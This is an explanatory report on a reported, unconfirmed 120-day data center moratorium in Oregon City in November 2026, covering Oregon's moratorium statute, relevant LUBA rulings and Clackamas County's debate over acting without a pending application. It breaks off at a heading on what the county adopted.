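# Oregon City's 120-day data center moratorium of November 2026

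## Data centers in Oregon and who decides where they go

A data center is a building or campus of computer servers that store and process data, including data for artificial intelligence (AI). Oregon has more than a hundred. They became a central issue in the state's 2026 elections, according to the Oregon Public Broadcasting (OPB) article *Oregon has more hyperscale data centers than all but one US state* (2026), and several communities responded with moratoriums. A moratorium is a temporary legal halt on accepting, reviewing or approving a kind of development. Oregon City, in Clackamas County on the southern edge of the Portland area, reportedly adopted one on November 4, 2026, the day after the midterm elections, pausing data center development for 120 days.

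A city decides how owners may use land inside its limits, while state bodies decide on data centers' pollution permits, set many of the electricity rates they pay and write the law behind their main tax breaks.

### What a data center needs

*Understanding Oregon's Data Center Industry* (Wirkkala, Walker and Ferreira, 2026), a study from the consulting firm ECOnorthwest and the University of Virginia, stresses that the industry is much older than the AI boom. Bank records, cloud storage, web searches and streamed video all depend on data centers. The servers stand in racks and run day and night. *Data Center Overview* (Omelchuck, 2026), a briefing by a retired industry executive, lists the equipment around them: transformers and switches that bring in grid power, an uninterruptible power supply for brief outages, backup generators with their diesel fuel, and a cooling plant.

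Servers need cooling because they turn almost all the electricity they use into heat. Engineers express a facility's power overhead as power usage effectiveness (PUE), its total power draw divided by the power that reaches the computing equipment. At a PUE of 1.2, a facility whose servers draw 50 megawatts (MW, the measure of data center size used here) draws 60 MW in total. Omelchuck gives a range of 1.3 to 1.8 for traditional designs, which move heat through a refrigerant and then evaporate water, in some cases millions of gallons a day. In a cool climate, an operator can instead blow filtered outside air past the racks, with a PUE of 1.05 to 1.2 and generally low water use. Racks built for AI give off too much heat for air alone, so operators pipe liquid to them. These systems use more water if they release the heat through a cooling tower, which evaporates water, than through a dry radiator.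 A proposed data center's water demand is therefore hard to judge until the developer names a cooling method.

Data centers have backup diesel generators because customers expect the servers to stay on when the grid fails. In *Why data centers pose an outsized threat to Eastern Oregon’s air quality*, Ehrlich (2026) compares the generators to train cars in size. A data center can need an air pollution permit because of these generators.

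The biggest change AI has brought to data centers is their scale. According to Omelchuck, a data center of the 1990s might have drawn a megawatt, the big ones of the 2000s drew tens of megawatts, and the large cloud computing sites of the 2010s drew hundreds. The largest AI campuses now draw a gigawatt, or 1,000 MW, which can be more than the local grid can deliver. The industry calls very large facilities that serve cloud and AI companies "hyperscale", though the term has no standard definition. In *Understanding Oregon’s Data Center Industry*, a set of preliminary findings from July, Wirkkala and Ferreira (2026) calculated that Oregon facilities dating from 2021 to 2025 average more than three times the computing power of those from 2010 to 2015.

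AI may not account for most of Oregon's data centers. Omelchuck's February 2026 tally listed the number of dedicated AI data centers in the state as zero, with a question mark. Digital Realty, which operates in Hillsboro, west of Portland, described most of its growth as unrelated to AI, according to the Oregon Data Center Advisory Committee's *Session 3* (2026), a summary of a hearing on land use. Governor Tina Kotek convened the committee in January 2026 to recommend state policy, and it submitted its final report on December 2. *Data centers in Oregon* (2026), by the tracking firm Cleanview, does not try to separate AI campuses from the rest, because most new campuses can do both AI and other work. That overlap would also make it difficult to apply a local rule only to AI.

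### Where Oregon's data centers are

The September study by Wirkkala and colleagues counts 111 operating facilities in Oregon and another 32 planned or under construction. Washington, Morrow, Umatilla and Crook counties hold about 81% of the operating facilities and more than 92% of their floor space.

Washington County's cluster is in and around Hillsboro, where companies such as Digital Realty, QTS and NTT run data centers, many of them for other firms. The other large cluster is near the Columbia River in the northeast of the state, where Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, has campuses at Boardman in Morrow County and at Hermiston and Umatilla in Umatilla County. Google's campus is farther west along the river at The Dalles. Apple and Meta have data centers at Prineville, in Crook County in central Oregon.

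The best available statewide figure for electrical capacity is 5,098 MW, which Stapilus took from Cleanview's count of 93 operating data centers for *Will data centers be Oregon's big political issue this fall?* (2026), a newspaper-style commentary of August 6. Stapilus describes this as power the sites "use", but it makes sense only as the most they could draw, because Wirkkala and Ferreira estimate that Oregon's data centers consumed 14.0 terawatt-hours in 2025, an average of roughly 1,600 MW. The capacity figure is also uncertain, since Baxtel's *Oregon Data Center Market*, a trade directory, lists 4,157 MW. The state has no more reliable figure. At a hearing in May, the Oregon Department of Energy acknowledged that it lacks complete data on installed capacity and compiles its information from several agencies (Oregon Data Center Advisory Committee, *Session 4*, 2026).

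Counts of Oregon's data centers differ by source. Cleanview listed 100 in operation as of November 15, 2026, counting only whole buildings, whereas some directories count separate rooms in one building as separate data centers. Baxtel lists 168 facilities. A Harvard-led team found 56 hyperscale facilities in Oregon between May 2024 and April 2025, second only to Virginia's 142, OPB reported. Wirkkala and colleagues count 67, classifying sites by how a company develops and runs them, with no minimum size. The average hyperscale facility in the Harvard-led study had a capacity of 40 MW. At full capacity, it would use about as much electricity in an hour as five American households use in a year.

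*A Climate Hawks Guide to Northwest Data Centers* (2025), from the regional research group Sightline, puts tax breaks and cheap renewable power first among the reasons the industry came to Oregon. Hillsboro also had undersea cable connections and a dense electrical network built for Intel's chip factories, according to Thompson and Lenoir (2026) in *Oregon Data Centers*, an analysis for the market research firm S&P Global. Water helped draw data centers to the northeast, where towns and public agencies that had not fully used their water rights could offer the surplus for cooling.

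Eastern Oregon has 70 operating data centers, including every operating hyperscale facility in the ECOnorthwest inventory, and western Oregon has 41. Of the 32 facilities in the pipeline, 23 are in western Oregon, and by Wirkkala and Ferreira's figures they would increase the region's data center floor space by about 80%. Washington County accounts for most of that increase. Their inventory does not name Clackamas County, which can have one facility at most, because the inventory groups together all counties with a single facility. The pipeline may not all be built. Thompson and Lenoir expect supply in Oregon to grow by 7% a year over the next five years, down from 29% a year between 2020 and 2025, as land and power around Hillsboro run short. They also note that some market commentators see developers looking beyond Hillsboro, but in August they could point to only one resulting project,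 in Salem.

### City, county and state

Oregon plans where growth should go before anyone applies to build. The state has adopted 19 planning goals, and each city and county writes a comprehensive plan to meet them. The Department of Land Conservation and Development (DLCD) oversees the system and gives local governments technical help, but it does not choose sites. Each plan takes effect through a local development code, which sets what owners may build, where, and to what standard. A city's code applies inside the city limits, and the county's code applies outside them.

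Every Oregon city has an urban growth boundary, the line inside which urban development is planned. *Data Center Development Trends in Oregon*, a DLCD staff briefing by Bateman, Greene and McIlvaine (2026), reports that about 80% of the state's data centers are inside these boundaries and the remaining 20% are in rural industrial zones. Rural sites are common in Morrow County, where the Port of Morrow supplies industrial water.

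A hyperscale project needs 50 to 150 acres or more. If no site that large is available, local governments can create one in two ways. A city can expand its urban growth boundary, usually by citing an economic study that shows it needs the land, and the state must acknowledge the change. Or a county can rezone rural land for industry and keep it under county control. If that land is zoned for farming, the applicant must justify an exception to the statewide goal that protects farmland. Bateman and colleagues estimated that data centers will need about 9,100 acres in eastern and central Oregon, of which about 6,500 would require one of these two steps. They also found that roughly two thirds of the industrial land added to urban growth boundaries since 2020, or due to be added, is for data centers.

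Cities in the Portland area have less freedom to expand because they share one urban growth boundary under a regional government called Metro. Neither Hillsboro nor Oregon City can extend the boundary alone.

A data center needs other permissions besides land use approval. The Oregon Department of Environmental Quality (DEQ) issues air and water pollution permits, including those for large sets of diesel generators. The governor can intervene in this permitting, and in October 2026 Kotek ordered state agencies to stop issuing environmental permits for new and expanded data centers. The Oregon Public Utility Commission sets electricity rates for investor-owned utilities such as Portland General Electric, while cooperatives and public utility districts set their own. Under a 2025 state law, the POWER Act, the commission has approved a separate rate class for data centers and other large users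 of 20 MW or more (Oladimeji, 2026, *Oregon Public Utility Commission Approves New Rate Class for Large Data Centers*).

The Oregon legislature created the enterprise zone program in 1985. New business investment in a zone can be exempt from local property tax, typically for three to five years, according to Sightline. Local governments sponsor the zones, so a city has some say over whether the tax break is available, but state law sets the terms. By August 2026, data centers had temporarily lost access to these tax breaks, Thompson and Lenoir note.

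### When the development code does not mention data centers

Many of the rules that apply to data centers were written before anyone expected one. Bateman and colleagues observe that the term has no settled definition, and DLCD had to create its own to count them. When a local code doesn't list data centers, planners generally fit them into a broader industrial category. Planners from Mackenzie, a design firm that works for data center developers, told the state committee that this is usual in urban areas, where industrial zones already have standards for design and for buffers between neighbors.

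The category matters because Oregon law requires cities and counties to judge an application by the criteria in their code. They have to approve a proposal that meets those criteria, and public opposition alone is not a ground for refusal. In Morrow County, data center campuses stand mostly on land zoned industrial since 1973. The county's planning director, Tamra Mabbott, told the committee that a data center there does not need a conditional use permit, which would give officials more room to weigh a project's effects on its surroundings. Staff compare the application with the standards, and the county generally approves it if it complies.

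Standards written for factories and warehouses can fail to cover many of the issues data centers raise. Building a data center campus in Morrow County can generate 800 to 1,200 vehicle trips a day. The county's ordinary review does not fully account for that traffic, so the county has at times had to negotiate separate road agreements. The county also reviews substations and transmission lines separately from the campus they serve, and it has no rule yet for what happens to a campus that becomes obsolete.

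People disagree about how far this is a defect. Ben Gordon of Central Oregon LandWatch, a conservation group, argued to the committee that data centers are not ordinary industrial projects, and that approving them one at a time hides their combined effect on farmland, water and transmission. Developers value the predictability of the current rules. Digital Realty named zoning certainty among its main reasons for choosing a location, and Mackenzie's planners warned that the industry changes too quickly for rigid definitions. Hillsboro's experience suggests that general planning tools can address some of the effects of data centers. According to the committee's summary, the city manages those near homes through zoning, setbacks, buffers and design standards. These tools regulate the building and its site but not its electricity supply, which is the source of much of the public concern.

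A city that finds its code inadequate can amend it, but that requires public notice and hearings and usually takes several months. Until then the old criteria stay in force, and Oregon law generally requires cities to judge an application by the rules that applied on the day the developer filed it. Developers who hear of a coming change may therefore rush to file before it takes effect. Hillsboro's mayor, Beach Pace, cited this risk as the reason for calling a moratorium vote at short notice in August 2026. In Salem, Stapilus reports, the council moved toward a moratorium too late to stop a $5 billion project whose developer had already submitted plans. A moratorium adopted in time blocks new applications while the city rewrites its code, for as long as state law allows.

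## What Oregon City decided on November 4, 2026

Oregon City reportedly voted for a 120-day pause on data centers, but the vote is unconfirmed. A limited search found no agenda, resolution, minutes or recording from the city commission, no notice to the state Department of Land Conservation and Development, and no news report of the decision. The vote may still have taken place, since small cities' decisions often get little coverage.

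The vote count and start date are unconfirmed. It is also unclear what the city counts as a data center, whether small ones are exempt, and whether the pause covers expansions and building permits as well as new applications. Other cities' moratoriums can't fill these gaps, because each city sets its own definitions and terms.

The commission's reasons are also unknown. Oregon law requires a city to adopt written findings that give the reasons and facts behind a moratorium. These findings would be the best evidence of what concerned the commission, and public testimony would show who objected and why.

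It is also unclear whether a developer had applied to build a data center in the city. Clackamas County had received no data center applications by early August, according to OPB's *Clackamas County to consider data center moratorium* (2026), but that does not cover applications made to the city.

### Possible confusion with other places

Oregon City is easy to confuse with other places in news coverage. A headline about an "Oregon city" usually refers to another city in the state. *Oregon city declares state of emergency over data center ban* (Udinmwen, 2026) is about Umatilla, which opposed the governor's halt on data centers. *Oregon mayor puts data center plan on hold pending November vote* (The Blade, 2026) is about Oregon, Ohio, which has its own data center dispute. A reader who saw only that headline could mistake it for the Oregon City story. News of a Clackamas County decision can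 also carry Oregon City's name because the city is the county seat.

A mix-up is plausible, but there is no direct evidence of one. The reported length makes confusion with Ohio somewhat less likely, because Oregon law limits moratoriums to 120 days, as Hillsboro's city attorney explained in Bartholomew (2026), *Hillsboro approves data center moratorium*. Hillsboro and Woodburn both adopted 120-day moratoriums, but on July 27 and September 14, so neither matches the reported date.

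*More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026), a national article published a week after the reported vote, also does not mention Oregon City. It covers Edmond, Memphis, Marshalltown and Boise. The omission is weak evidence that the vote did not happen, because the article describes only a few examples.

### The dates, if the vote took place

If the pause began on November 4, it ends on March 4, 2027, using the same method by which the City of Hillsboro counts its own 120 days from July 27 to November 24. A later start would delay the end date by the same number of days. The city could also extend the pause, according to *Washington County Will Not Pause New Data Center Projects for Now* (Megaw, 2026).

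An Oregon city must notify DLCD at least 45 days before it holds a hearing and acts on a moratorium. To hold a hearing and vote on November 4, Oregon City would have had to give notice by September 20, more than six weeks before the election. Woodburn gave its notice on July 31, and its council held the hearing and voted 45 days later, on September 14, according to the city's *Woodburn Declares A 120-Day Data Center Moratorium* (2026).

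The election result therefore could not have prompted Oregon City to start work on a moratorium, though it could have affected the final vote. Greenwood reports that Boise's mayor proposed a moratorium on November 6 and the council approved it on November 10. Oregon's notice rule would not allow a city to act that quickly.

Readers can also use the rule to check the report by looking in DLCD's files for a notice from Oregon City. One dated September 20 or earlier would show that the city had at least planned to consider a moratorium in time for a November 4 vote.

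## The Oregon law behind the 120 days

The 120-day figure comes from state law, which has regulated local moratoriums since 1980. The rules are sections 197.505 to 197.540 of the Oregon Revised Statutes (ORS), in the Oregon Legislature's *Comprehensive Land Use Planning* (2025). The legislature declared there that moratoriums can hurt property owners and the housing and economic plans of neighboring governments, but can still be "both necessary and desirable", particularly when they are short and narrow.

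### What counts as a moratorium

The current statute does not define "moratorium". The statute did define it in 1990, but only as a "pattern or practice" of holding up permits to divide urban land or build homes on it, according to *Davis v. City of Bandon* (Holstun, 1990). The Land Use Board of Appeals (LUBA), the state tribunal that reviews local land use decisions, issued that ruling. The law would probably not have covered a halt on building data centers then. The legislature has since extended the rules to all "construction or land development", including on rural land.

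A city can't avoid these rules by freezing permits informally. Under ORS 197.524, a local government that makes a practice of delaying or stopping permits must adopt either a formal moratorium or a "public facilities strategy", a separate procedure with its own hearing and findings. Refusing a project because it conflicts with the city's plan or code is not such a practice. According to *Moratoria*, the Oregon Land Use Board of Appeals' digest of its rulings, the board held in 1999 that the city of Stayton had imposed a moratorium by refusing to consider annexation requests until it updated its land inventory. In 2016 the board held that Corvallis's denial of a road application that did not meet city code was not a moratorium.

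### Notice, findings and a hearing

Besides notifying DLCD, a city must write findings that justify the moratorium and hold a public hearing on both. The notice is due at least 45 days before the final hearing, so the city can hold work sessions and earlier hearings in the meantime. The city doesn't need DLCD's approval, but any state agency can appeal a moratorium.

A moratorium requires longer notice than an ordinary change to the development code. For a code change, the state can require notice 20 to 35 days before the first hearing. A city can give late notice of a code change in an emergency, but the moratorium rules have no emergency exception.

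The findings matter most if someone appeals, because LUBA bases its review on the city's record. The city must base the findings on "reasonably available information". In *Davis*, LUBA read that phrase to mean that a city does not have to produce studies that would be unreasonably difficult, expensive or slow. The required findings depend on which of two grounds the city chooses.

### A shortage of public facilities

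A city can adopt a moratorium on urban land to prevent a shortage of public facilities that would otherwise occur while the moratorium is in effect. It must show how far demand from new development would exceed capacity and how much of that capacity it has already committed. It must limit the moratorium to the areas where the shortage would occur. If it allocates any remaining capacity, it must accommodate housing and economic development as much as possible.

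Sandy, another city in Clackamas County, used this ground in its *Resolution No. 2025-14* (2025). Its sewage treatment plant discharges into Tickle Creek under a DEQ permit. Population growth and surface water leaking into the sewers caused the plant to exceed its permit limits in some weather. DEQ and the Environmental Protection Agency took enforcement action, and a 2023 federal consent decree capped new sewer connections. The decree counts connections in equivalent residential units, each roughly the sewage flow of one home.

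When Sandy's council adopted the moratorium on June 2, 2025, the city had 385.6 units left. It had allocated 376.1 of them to projects whose developers had applied before its first moratorium in October 2022. That left 9.5 units for the whole city, and the council reserved them for urgent cases, such as failed septic systems, and for some duplexes.

These figures made the findings fairly simple to write. The moratorium covered the whole city because the sewer system serves the whole city. State law also requires a city to adopt a program within 60 days to correct the shortage, and Sandy used the steps in the consent decree as its program. Sandy had notified DLCD on April 15, 48 days before the hearing and vote.

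A moratorium can fail on appeal even when a city is short of sewer capacity. In *Western Pacific Development, Inc. v. City of Brookings* (1991), the Oregon Land Use Board of Appeals invalidated Brookings' moratorium. According to the board's digest, the city had counted some of its sewer capacity as committed without adequately explaining why, and had allocated most of the rest without doing enough for housing. Sandy, by contrast, could trace nearly all of its remaining capacity to specific projects.

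Sandy's moratorium applies to any development that adds sewage, including subdivisions and food carts outside existing food cart sites. Developments with their own septic systems are exempt. A data center moratorium instead stops one kind of building, regardless of how much sewage a project would add.

The shortage ground is therefore a poor fit for a city with no data center proposal. The city would have to show that a shortage would occur during the moratorium, without a project from which to estimate water or sewer demand. An electricity shortage would be even harder to use, because the shortage cases in LUBA's digest concern sewers, water systems and roads, not power.

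### Compelling need

A city that can't show a shortage of public facilities must show a "compelling need". On urban land, this requires at least five findings:

1. Existing development rules and other applicable law are inadequate to prevent "irrevocable public harm" from development in the affected area.
2. The moratorium is narrow enough that it does not unreasonably restrict needed housing, or the supply of commercial and industrial facilities, in or near the city.
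3. Other ways to achieve the city's aims are unsatisfactory, for reasons the city must state.
4. The harm of not acting outweighs the effects on other local governments, including any demand for development that shifts to them.
5. The city has enough resources to finish the new rules before the moratorium ends.

The list for rural land, which matters mainly to counties, is shorter. A county doesn't have to weigh the effects on other governments, but it must have a work plan and a schedule.

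*Davis* shows how LUBA applies these requirements. In February 1990 the coastal city of Bandon adopted a moratorium of about 120 days on home building at Coquille Point, 18 acres overlooking a wildlife refuge for seabirds and seals. This moratorium was the third of four in a row, and LUBA had invalidated the first two. The city wanted time to tighten its zoning and to seek federal and state money to buy the land for a park.

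Bandon argued that new houses would do irrevocable harm to the land and the wildlife habitat offshore. LUBA rejected this finding because the city had not discussed its existing zoning limits on building or explained why they would fail. The city also argued that new houses would irrevocably harm the effort to fund the park, probably ending it. LUBA accepted this argument, citing the national significance of the site. Landowners complained that the city's plan for finishing its new rules was vague. LUBA found the plan adequate because the city had named the kinds of measures it was considering and had hired a lawyer to help.

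The landowners then went to the Oregon Court of Appeals, which upheld the moratorium in *Davis v. City of Bandon* (Richardson, 1991). The court agreed with the landowners that the legislature meant cities to use moratoriums rarely, but it saw no error in Bandon's use of one. It also held that a city does not have to consider every alternative someone might suggest.

The requirement for adequate resources came up again in Hillsboro in 2026. Adam Capage of Renewable Northwest, an advocacy group whose members include battery developers, told the city that it had a work plan for data centers but none for battery storage facilities. The council included both in its moratorium.

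### How long a moratorium can last

The 120-day limit applies only to compelling-need moratoriums on urban land. A shortage moratorium can last six months from the date the city adopts its program to correct the shortage, and the city can extend it up to three times, by up to six months each time. The statute sets no maximum for a compelling-need moratorium on rural land. *Kovash v. Columbia County*, another LUBA ruling (Ryan, 2015), reports that the county nevertheless chose 120 days for a 2015 marijuana business moratorium that covered mostly rural land.

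To extend a 120-day moratorium, a city must give DLCD 14 days' notice and hold another public hearing. It must then adopt written findings that the problem still exists and that the city is making reasonable progress, and set a specific length for the extension, up to six months. If Oregon City's moratorium began on the reported date, it would end on March 4, 2027, and an extension could continue it until early September. The current text does not specify how many times a city can extend a compelling-need moratorium, while the 1990 version expressly allowed more than one extension.

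A city can't use an extension to change the moratorium's terms. The Court of Appeals held in 2008 that a city must repeat the full adoption procedure to amend a moratorium, according to a case note in Public.Law's *ORS 197.520 Manner of declaring moratorium*. A city that finds a gap in its definition of a data center would therefore have to give another 45 days' notice to fix it.

A city can also adopt one moratorium after another for years. Sandy extended its October 2022 moratorium once, replaced it in June 2023, and repeated the process in 2024 and 2025. When it adopted the June 2025 resolution, the city had been under a moratorium for more than two and a half years.

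### Who can challenge a moratorium

Only LUBA can hear an initial challenge to a moratorium, since the statute excludes the circuit courts. A city, county, special district or state agency can bring one, as can any person whose interests the moratorium substantially affects. According to LUBA's digest, this includes a landowner who can't develop a property as its zoning allows. The challenger does not need to have spoken at the city's hearing, but must appeal within 21 days after the decision becomes final.

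LUBA considers only whether the city followed the moratorium statute. It cannot review a moratorium against the statewide planning goals, and it must accept the city's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them. If the city did not comply, LUBA must invalidate the moratorium.

An appeal may take longer than the moratorium. LUBA upheld Bandon's moratorium four months after it expired. LUBA invalidated Columbia County's in September 2015, three weeks after the original 120 days ran out. By then the county had extended it by six months. A developer who wins an appeal may therefore gain little time unless the city has extended its moratorium.

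### Applications already filed

ORS 227.178(3), in the Oregon Legislature's *City Planning and Zoning*, requires a city to judge an application by the standards in force on the filing date, and a similar rule binds counties. The Oregon Land Use Board of Appeals (LUBA) calls this the "goal-post rule" in *Permits*, another digest of its decisions. FlawFinder's *Oregon Revised Statutes Chapter 227 § 227.178*, a commercial copy of the statute last updated in March 2026, includes a new option for housing developers to choose later standards, but the rule for data centers is unchanged.

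A developer can secure the old standards without a finished application. If the application is incomplete, the city has 30 days to say what is missing, and the developer has until 180 days after the original filing to respond. A developer could therefore file an incomplete application the day before a 120-day moratorium begins and finish it after the moratorium ends. Once the application is complete, the city generally has 120 days to decide, a deadline separate from the limit on moratoriums. If the city misses that deadline, the developer can ask a circuit court to order approval.

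Projects whose developers applied before July 27 can continue under Hillsboro's moratorium, according to the City of Hillsboro's *Land Use Moratorium Enacted on Data Centers & BESS Facilities* (2026). Sandy kept processing land use applications filed before its first moratorium, but it limited the building permits those projects would later need. An early application can protect a developer from new zoning standards, but it doesn't guarantee that construction will start on time.

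The goal-post rule gives cities a reason to act before a developer applies, which Salem learned only after one had. But the 45-day notice requirement makes this harder, because the city must keep accepting applications under the old code until it votes. Developers who already have a site and a preliminary design are best placed to apply during that time.

### Compelling need without an application

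The statute does not specify whether a city or county can show compelling need without a pending application. LUBA's digest lists no case about a data center moratorium and none that settles this question. The two closest cases are *Davis*, which supports the position of a city with no applicant, and *Kovash*, which supports that of the city's opponents.

In *Davis*, one landowner had already applied to build a house and another seemed likely to apply. LUBA agreed with Bandon that applications could arrive at any time and that the city would have to judge them by its existing rules. The landowners argued that this was the goal-post rule working as intended, so it could not cause public harm. The Court of Appeals disagreed, reasoning that moratoriums exist because current rules are sometimes inadequate and cities need a way to suspend them for a limited time.

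A city with no applicant can extend that reasoning. Its current code would apply to the first developer who files, so a moratorium adopted in response to that application would come too late to change the rules for the project, and the data center could stand for decades. Having no applicant also makes some of the other findings easier to support, because a short pause is then less likely to restrict the supply of industrial buildings or shift development to neighboring cities.

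*Davis* has limits as a precedent. Bandon had a real application and an unusually valuable site, and LUBA warned that the city's caution "might not be warranted or supportable in all circumstances".

*Kovash* provides the best argument against such a moratorium. Columbia County wanted time to write zoning rules for medical and recreational marijuana together, after the state had finished its own regulations. In its findings, the county said that zoning could address the harms it feared, including odors, crime and businesses opening near children. LUBA concluded that the county should therefore have adopted zoning rules, and that avoiding doing the work twice was "administrative convenience", not a compelling need.

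LUBA also considered how much time the county had. The county had been able to regulate medical marijuana dispensaries for about 14 months before it adopted the moratorium. Recreational businesses could not apply for state licenses until January 2016, which left another eight months to write rules for them. An opponent of a data center moratorium could similarly argue that if nobody has applied, the city has time to amend its code in the usual way.

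Changing the code may not take much longer than adopting a moratorium. Hillsboro scheduled 62 days between the public notice of its first code changes and the council's second reading, according to the City of Hillsboro's *Data Centers in Hillsboro* (2026). But the city had to reassign staff to meet that schedule and warned that its work on housing rules might slow down. The 62 days do not include earlier research and drafting. Developers could also apply under the old code throughout.

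The part of *Kovash* about recreational marijuana is less of a problem for a city that already allows data centers in its industrial zones, because a developer could apply there at any time. The part about medical marijuana is harder to answer, because LUBA counted the county's earlier inaction against the county. Data centers had been a public issue in Oregon for months before November 2026, so a city that adopted a moratorium then would need to explain why it had not changed its code sooner.

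It would also need to identify a harm. Hillsboro states that its findings "do not conclude" that data centers harm its environment or economy, only that there are enough questions to justify studying them. That may be legally risky, because the statute requires a finding that existing law cannot prevent irrevocable public harm. A city with no data center proposal has even less evidence of harm, since it does not know the size, location or cooling method of any future project.

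An opponent could also cite Governor Kotek's October order to stop issuing environmental permits for data centers and argue that "other applicable law" already prevented the harm. The city could answer that the order does not stop a developer from filing a land use application and securing review under the old standards.

A city can probably show compelling need without a pending application. The statute does not require one, and requiring one would defeat much of the purpose of a moratorium. But the city's findings would have to identify the inadequate parts of its code, describe a lasting harm that those parts could allow, and explain why an ordinary code amendment would take too long. If the city's only reason were that it wanted more time to study data centers, *Kovash* suggests that LUBA would invalidate the moratorium.

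## Clackamas County's debate without an applicant

The commissioners of Clackamas County, whose seat is Oregon City, began discussing data centers four months before the city's reported vote. No developer had applied to build one on land the county regulates, so the commissioners faced a question that *Davis* and *Kovash* leave open, whether a local government can halt a kind of building that nobody has proposed. County staff advised them to wait for the state to act. One later news article suggests that the commissioners started work on a moratorium anyway, but a final vote is unconfirmed.

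Because Oregon City's own reasons are unknown, the county's debate is also the best available record of what local officials were worried about.

### July 7: tax revenue and drawbacks

The board has five members: Chair Craig Roberts and Commissioners Diana Helm, Paul Savas, Martha Schrader and Ben West. They asked staff for a briefing on data centers because of growing regional interest in them. The July 7 session was for information only.

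The staff worksheet for the session, Clackamas County's *Data Center Potential Policy* (2026), used national figures to give reasons for and against data centers. Average home internet use rose from 150 gigabytes a month in 2018 to more than 750 in 2025. But data centers used about 4.4% of US electricity in 2023 and could use 12% by 2028, and a single one can use up to 5 million gallons of water a day.

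*Data centers in Clackamas County?* (Bartholomew, 2026) reports that the commissioners were interested in the tax revenue because the county had faced several years of budget shortfalls. Helm, the most enthusiastic, told the board that people get upset at the words "data center" but that "we can and we should" have them. She pointed out that smartphones, cloud storage and AI depend on data centers, and she thought the commercial real estate market made it a good time to build them. Helm and Dan Johnson, the county's director of transportation and development, stressed that many data centers are much smaller than the hyperscale campuses in the news.

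A one-year state pause on new enterprise zone tax breaks for data centers had begun on June 6. Johnson told the commissioners that developers could still build without the tax break. The pause could make a data center more attractive to a county short of money, because a new one in an affected zone would pay property tax from the start.

The commissioners were concerned about noise, heat, water and power. Schrader worried about the electrical grid's capacity and higher rates for other customers. On the day of the session, the Oregon Public Utility Commission approved a 29.7% rate increase for Portland General Electric's data center customers and small cuts for households and small businesses. The decision partly addressed Schrader's concern about rates, but not the one about the grid.

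The board made no decision and planned to return to the subject with draft policy guidelines.

### The Siemens data center

Staff told the commissioners on July 7 that the county had no data centers. OPB then learned that the technology company Siemens runs one on its campus in Wilsonville. A county spokesperson said staff had meant unincorporated Clackamas County, the land outside any city, where the county controls zoning. Wilsonville is a city with its own development code.

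OPB reported that, as of early August, the Siemens facility was the only data center in the county that state or county officials knew of. County Administrator Gary Schmidt told the board on August 4 that the county still had no applications for another.

### August 4: Helm changes her position

Helm brought data centers back to the board on August 4 as her own agenda item (Clackamas County, 2026). She now wanted a countywide moratorium until state lawmakers could take up the matter in their 2027 session. She said she had heard from people who had worked in AI and data centers and "who highly recommend we don't allow them in Clackamas County".

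Helm, appointed to the board in 2025, was also three months from an election. She was running to keep her seat against R.W. Smith, an environmental consultant whose campaign website listed opposition to data centers among his top priorities. A DHM Research poll had recently found that more than 70% of registered voters viewed data centers negatively. Helm did not cite the election as a reason, and the timing alone is not enough to show that it was one.

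Savas, who was also running for re-election, wanted the county to act before it could "get an application that we're not prepared for".

The commissioners indicated that they would vote on a moratorium the following week. Under the 45-day notice rule, they could not have adopted one that soon. They could only have told staff to start the process.

### The staff memo of August 11

Johnson and assistant county counsel Caleb Huegel set out what the county could do in a memo for the next meeting, *Data Center Potential Policy Options* (2026). The memo identifies noise for neighboring property owners and strain on the local electrical system as the two main concerns from the board's discussions.

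The county's code allows data centers in its general industrial, light industrial and business park zones, and probably in several commercial zones. Where the code allows a data center outright, land use review covers only the building's structural design, circulation on the site, landscaping and similar standards. The code has no special standards for data center noise. An applicant must also submit preliminary statements from the water, sewer and surface water providers that they can serve the project. Johnson and Huegel mention no such statement from the electric utility, so county review would reveal a water shortage more reliably than a power shortage.

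The memo gives the board five options:

1. Amend the development code to limit where data centers can go and to reduce their effects on neighbors.
2. Consider limiting enterprise zone tax breaks for data centers.
3. Start the process of adopting a moratorium, along with a program to correct the problem behind it.
4. Combine some of these measures.
5. Leave the code and tax breaks alone, and return to the subject after the 2027 legislative session.

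Johnson and Huegel recommended waiting. If the legislature changed the land use rules for data centers in 2027, the county might have to revise or discard its own amendments and repeat the public hearings.

Staff time was the other obstacle. The county plans its code changes two years at a time and limits the list to what its budget can support. Work on data center rules would have to wait until 2028 unless the board postponed another project. The projects already under way included changes that state law required by January 1, 2027, and new housing standards, which were partly funded by a grant and followed a schedule agreed with DLCD. The county also planned a full code overhaul that Johnson and Huegel called "long overdue". A moratorium would displace some of this work too, because the county would have to write new rules while the moratorium was in effect.

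The county had little control over the tax breaks. It sponsors only one of the five enterprise zones in Clackamas County, North Urban Clackamas County, and does so jointly. It would need the agreement of the cities of Milwaukie and Gladstone to change the criteria there. To qualify for a standard enterprise zone exemption, a business must increase its full-time permanent staff by 10%, maintain a minimum number of jobs, sign an agreement with local job training providers and pay a fee of 0.1% of its planned investment, or $1 million for a $1 billion data center.

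Without a formal moratorium, the board also could not tell staff to stop processing data center applications. Johnson and Huegel gave the 120-day limit without noting that it applies only to urban land, so the county may have had more freedom on its rural land than the memo suggests.

### Whether to act before an application arrives

Savas's argument is strong because the goal-post rule would hold the county to its current code for the first data center application. Johnson and Huegel estimated that a code amendment would take six to nine months. If the board had ordered one on August 11, developers could have applied under the old rules until early 2027. A moratorium could have stopped those applications much sooner, since the county could have held its hearing and voted as early as September 25.

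The case for waiting depends on how likely an application was during those months. The county had received none, and DLCD identifies Washington County, central Oregon and the Umatilla Basin as the main growth markets for data centers. A hyperscale campus would also need a site of at least 50 acres. An application was probably more likely for a smaller data center, which could fit on an ordinary industrial site or in a business park and could still disturb neighbors with noise.

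OPB's two articles on the county's debate quote no business group opposing a moratorium. County staff made the main arguments against one because they worried about duplicated work and delays to other projects. Helm made an economic case for data centers in July but had dropped it by August.

Helm's plan to hold off data centers until the legislature acted also had a legal weakness. Under *Kovash*, a county can't justify a moratorium by saying it wants to avoid changing its zoning twice, or by citing harms that zoning rules could prevent. Johnson and Huegel had offered the board such rules as an option, so opponents could have used their memo as evidence against a county moratorium.

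The memo would have created a second problem for a moratorium on urban land, because the county would have had to find that it had the resources to finish new rules before the moratorium ended. Even if staff had started writing on August 11, a six-month project would have lasted until February 11, 2027. A 120-day moratorium adopted on September 25 would have expired on January 23, so the county would have needed an extension.

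A narrow code amendment would have been easier to defend. At the July session, Johnson had suggested limiting data centers to industrial areas, and the county could have combined that change with a noise standard. The county would still have had to postpone another project and accept the risk that someone would apply before the new rules took effect. That risk seems modest, since the county had no applicants.

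### What the county adopted

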